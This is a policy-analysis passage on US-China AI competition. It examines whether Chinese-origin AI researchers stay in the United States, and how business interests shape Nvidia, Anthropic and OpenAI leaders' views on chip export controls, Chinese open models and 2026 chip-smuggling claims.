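Easier visas would do the United States little good if the researchers soon went home. In the Carnegie study *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) examined how many stayed, using a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. The sample included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three worked in other countries.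 Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

With only 100 people in the sample, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. Even 79 percent is high for a period of visa delays, pandemic travel bans and growing suspicion of Chinese scientists. The result supports the case for admitting more researchers, since most of those who come seem to stay. It gives less support to the claim that harsh policies are driving out people who already have careers in America.

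The bigger change is among researchers who never come to the United States. In the 2019 sample, 56 percent of Chinese-origin authors were studying or working in the United States and 37 percent in China. By 2025, according to Carnegie's later count, 69 percent worked in China. Visas are only one possible reason, and easier visas would not remove another, the appeal of the work available in China. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago researchers had few chances to work at the frontier of AI in China, while many Chinese companies and universities now offer them.

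Some experienced people do go back. In Zegart and Johnston's 2026 update, most of the DeepSeek authors with long American careers had returned to China. This doesn't contradict the Carnegie result, because a list of DeepSeek's authors leaves out nearly everyone who stayed in America and so can't be used to estimate how many leave.

A few returnees can still matter a great deal, which the 87 percent retention rate doesn't show because it counts everyone equally. Of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who left, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large AI-focused technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

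### The espionage objection

The main security objection to hiring Chinese nationals is that some might pass secrets to China, willingly or under pressure. Younis raised the worry himself at the Hill and Valley Forum, because his company works closely with the Pentagon. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that some of an AI company's secrets are worth $100 million and fit into a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal such secrets, and thought they might be succeeding.

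Neither man concluded that American companies should stop hiring Chinese researchers. Younis wanted rules aimed at China and other adversaries that would not "throw the baby out with the bathwater", but he did not explain how they would distinguish spies from the Chinese doctoral graduates he hoped to attract. Amodei asked for more government help protecting the companies but still wanted DeepSeek's engineers to come.

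Suspicion of Chinese researchers also does harm. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers in America collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The failed cases don't prove that espionage is rare, because successful spies may never face charges. But a company that refused to hire Chinese nationals would still have to guard against hackers and its other employees, and would leave a large share of the field's best researchers to its competitors, including those in China.

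## How far business interests explain the disagreement

Huang sells chips and wanted to sell more to China, while Amodei sells access to AI models and wanted his Chinese competitors to have fewer chips. Each man's view of China's AI researchers suited his company, and critics of both said so. Business interests explain a good deal about which facts each man stressed and which policy he favoured. They explain OpenAI's behaviour less well, and they don't show that anything an executive said was false.

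### What each company stood to gain or lose

Nvidia had the most at stake. After the government restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, the company wrote off $5.5 billion, and Huang told Stratechery that no company had ever written off so much inventory. He said Nvidia had also walked away from $15 billion of sales that would have brought in perhaps $3 billion in taxes. He estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, which he compared to all of Boeing.

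The last figure was probably a little premature. Two weeks earlier, Huang had told CNBC that China would be a $50 billion market in "the next couple or three years" (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*). The figure also covers the whole market, which Nvidia would have had to share with Huawei and others. AMD, which sells competing chips, expected the new controls to cost it $1.5 billion in revenue.

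DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, wrote that Nvidia's own documents from 2024 showed it had given DeepSeek extensive technical help (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Moolenaar accepted that there was no public sign of any military use at the time, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a "legitimate commercial partner" (quoted in Nellis, 2026). So when Huang praised DeepSeek's engineers, he was praising people who used his chips and had worked with his staff.

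Anthropic and OpenAI buy chips rather than sell them, so limits on sales to China cost them nothing directly and hold back their Chinese competitors. Both sell closed models, which customers can use only through the company, while DeepSeek lets anyone download its models for free. When the government asked for advice on AI policy in 2025, OpenAI described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and called the combination a threat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. The first two complaints are about the Chinese state, but the third is about a product that costs less than OpenAI's.

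OpenAI also stood to gain from looser US rules on chip exports to other countries. Huang told Stratechery that a new Saudi company, Humain, hoped to host foreign firms such as OpenAI in data centres full of Nvidia chips. The diffusion rule would have restricted such projects, and Altman welcomed the decision to drop it.

All these companies compete for researchers, many of whom come from China. Meta is the clearest example. A list of its superintelligence team that leaked in July 2025 had 44 people on it, half of them from China. Such a company has good reason to speak well of Chinese researchers and to want easy visas, whatever it thinks about chip exports. This may be why executives who disagreed about export controls sounded so similar when they talked about talent.

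### The charge of self-interest

In May 2025, Reuters reported in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard that the US technology industry had "seized on" worries about DeepSeek and Huawei to lobby for friendlier policies, including looser controls on chip exports. *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China*, a commentary published in The Diplomat in February 2025, had connected the industry's alarm about DeepSeek with the money that an arms race brings. Together, the two articles could explain almost any position an executive might take as a business interest, since a company can use DeepSeek to ask for fewer restrictions or for more support.

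Amodei's essay on DeepSeek angered many people in China. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collects replies from chat groups of Chinese engineers, product managers and investors. Many of them thought he was partly right but had left out important facts. One person wrote, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." Another, an engineer, complained that Amodei, Altman and others were now picking political sides.

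The longest reply, by an engineer whom Geopolitechs does not name, is more useful because he mostly does not discuss motives. He agrees with Amodei that DeepSeek's success was a predictable step and came from excellent engineering. He concedes that chip limits may delay some Chinese breakthroughs, but denies that they can decide the race in the long run, because China will find other hardware and other sources of capital. The two disagree less than it seems, because Amodei hoped for a lead of two years at most, and a delay is roughly what he wanted.

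Huang's critics became much louder in late 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren told him at a December hearing that he had endangered national security for years to raise Nvidia's profits (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also said he had successfully lobbied to remove new chip restrictions from the previous year's defence bill (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*).

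Huang never hid that Nvidia wanted the sales. In the Stratechery interview, he listed the lost revenue alongside lost taxes and jobs, and said that "every company should want their country to win". He treats Nvidia's success and America's as nearly the same thing. In the same interview, he said that Nvidia had only a handful of people in Washington, while most companies of its size had hundreds. In his written testimony to the Senate, he said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully.

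### Whether the view came before the stake

Amodei argued for tighter chip controls in The Wall Street Journal in early January 2025, about two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. He therefore did not make up the argument after R1 embarrassed American companies. But he already had a business reason to want weaker competitors, since Anthropic was selling Claude and DeepSeek had released V3 in December.

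The timing looks worse for Huang. He began repeating that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese the same month the government restricted the H20, and within weeks he was using the figure to argue against chip limits. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that he had never wanted to think about government, he answered, "I never had to." Still, people usually start to argue about a rule when it affects them, and their arguments may well be right. Nvidia had also opposed the diffusion rule before the H20 was restricted.

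### Statements that cost the company something

An executive who says things that hurt his company is more likely to believe them. Anthropic's statements about China cost it at least one researcher. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who studied at Tsinghua and Stanford, joined the company in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He left after a year for Google DeepMind. (He is not the Yao Shunyu who went from OpenAI to the Chinese company Tencent.)

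In his blog post *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 percent of his decision to leave Anthropic to the company's "anti-china statements". He objected especially to a public announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description, but did not see how he could stay. The other 60 percent was more complicated, and he said he couldn't share most of it because it involved internal information. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) also gives the company's stance on China as a reason for his departure.

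This is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, since they must have known that such language would drive away some researchers at a company with many Chinese employees. But the evidence isn't strong, because a company might accept losing a few researchers if it expected chip limits to hold back its competitors.

Other critics of Anthropic think something besides sales explains its views on China. The ChinAI newsletter post *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares those views to religious dogma, held with more confidence than the facts allow. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a former employee, Coxon, described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of China", which can help a company justify pushing ahead. He added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left after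 four months, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had a financial interest too.

Statements by Huang that hurt Nvidia are harder to find. He calls Huawei "formidable", which is rare praise for a chief executive to give a competitor, but Huawei's strength is the main reason he gives for letting Nvidia sell in China. He told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. That position costs Nvidia little while American companies are buying most of the world's AI computing power anyway.

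### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

If business interests determined these views, companies with the same interests would agree. They agreed on visas, where every employer wanted access to more talent. AMD's Lisa Su, whose company also sells chips, joined Altman in welcoming the end of the diffusion rule. But in July 2026 the two leading sellers of closed models took different positions.

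That month Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone could download. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning about such models for weeks, and one OpenAI executive had spoken of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Huang said American companies shouldn't be afraid to use "excellent" Chinese models. A group of American start-ups that depended on these models urged the White House not to restrict them, and one founder said hundreds of companies would "instantly die".

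On 24 July, Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter in defence of open models. Meta, Microsoft and others had signed it, and OpenAI's name appeared on a longer list that Microsoft published. Anthropic did not sign. A few days later Amodei wrote that he too opposed a ban, which he called protectionist and ineffective, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. He said he cared more about limiting chip exports, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, and testing all models for safety. He also doubted the signatories' claim that open models help cyber defenders more than attackers.

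Forlini was not persuaded by any of them and wrote that everyone commenting had a business interest in preventing the ban. Companies that run open models need chips, and Nvidia may depend more on these companies as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit, a software company that signed the letter, builds on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap. OpenAI may have feared the government deciding which models companies can offer.

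Business interests explain the positions of Nvidia and Replit well, but they are a less convincing explanation for the sellers of closed models. A ban would have removed a cheap competitor from the American market, so if OpenAI had supported one, critics would have attributed that to self-interest too. Since self-interest could explain either position, it doesn't explain much about why OpenAI took the one it did.

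Amodei's position was partly against his company's interest. He rejected the policy that would have helped Anthropic's sales most directly, but the chip limits and distillation rules he preferred would also hinder Moonshot. He has consistently asked for those chip limits since before R1's release, which makes it more likely that he believes in them.

### Huang's resignation and the smuggling claims

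In November 2026 Nvidia's business with Chinese customers came under much closer scrutiny, centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing on Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. According to Croucher, investigators had been examining whether Megaspeed's chips reached China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its records of those sales. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it stopped voluntarily, without any formal warning from the government.

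Huang resigned on 12 November over a personal matter. Five days later the board ruled out his return, but on 23 November it reinstated him (Stanciuc, 2026, *'I can't wait to get back to work'*). Nvidia said it was confident, based on input senior US officials had given the board, that his return posed no national security risk. Independent directors are still investigating, and the board has set up a new committee to oversee export controls.

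On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang for about 12 hours. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the transcript, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). In a written statement, he denied any breach of export law. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

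By the Senate hearing two days later, Huang had changed his wording, writing that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips" and that he had seen recent reports raising questions about it. He told the senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

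For years Huang had said with confidence that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). That claim was wrong. It suited Nvidia, but evidence of diversion would have supported Huang's argument that chip limits can't stop China. Saying that chips were getting through would also have invited questions about Nvidia's customers and probably stricter rules. The company's interest explains his claim better than his own theory does, though he may simply have believed it.

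It took physical and statistical evidence to show that the claim was wrong. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese customs recorded 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded sending to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them, so the gap suggests that servers travelled through other countries. Many were ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they contained AI chips. The article puts their value at $11 billion or more in 2026. Some might contain H200s that the Commerce Department had licensed, so not all were necessarily smuggled.

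The smuggling also makes Chinese models weaker evidence for Huang's view of talent, because the engineers who built them may have had more good chips than he acknowledged. It does not affect his claim about the number of researchers, which was roughly right for people of Chinese origin, though he had the same commercial reason to make both claims. Amodei, whose company had the opposite interest, also underestimated smuggling.
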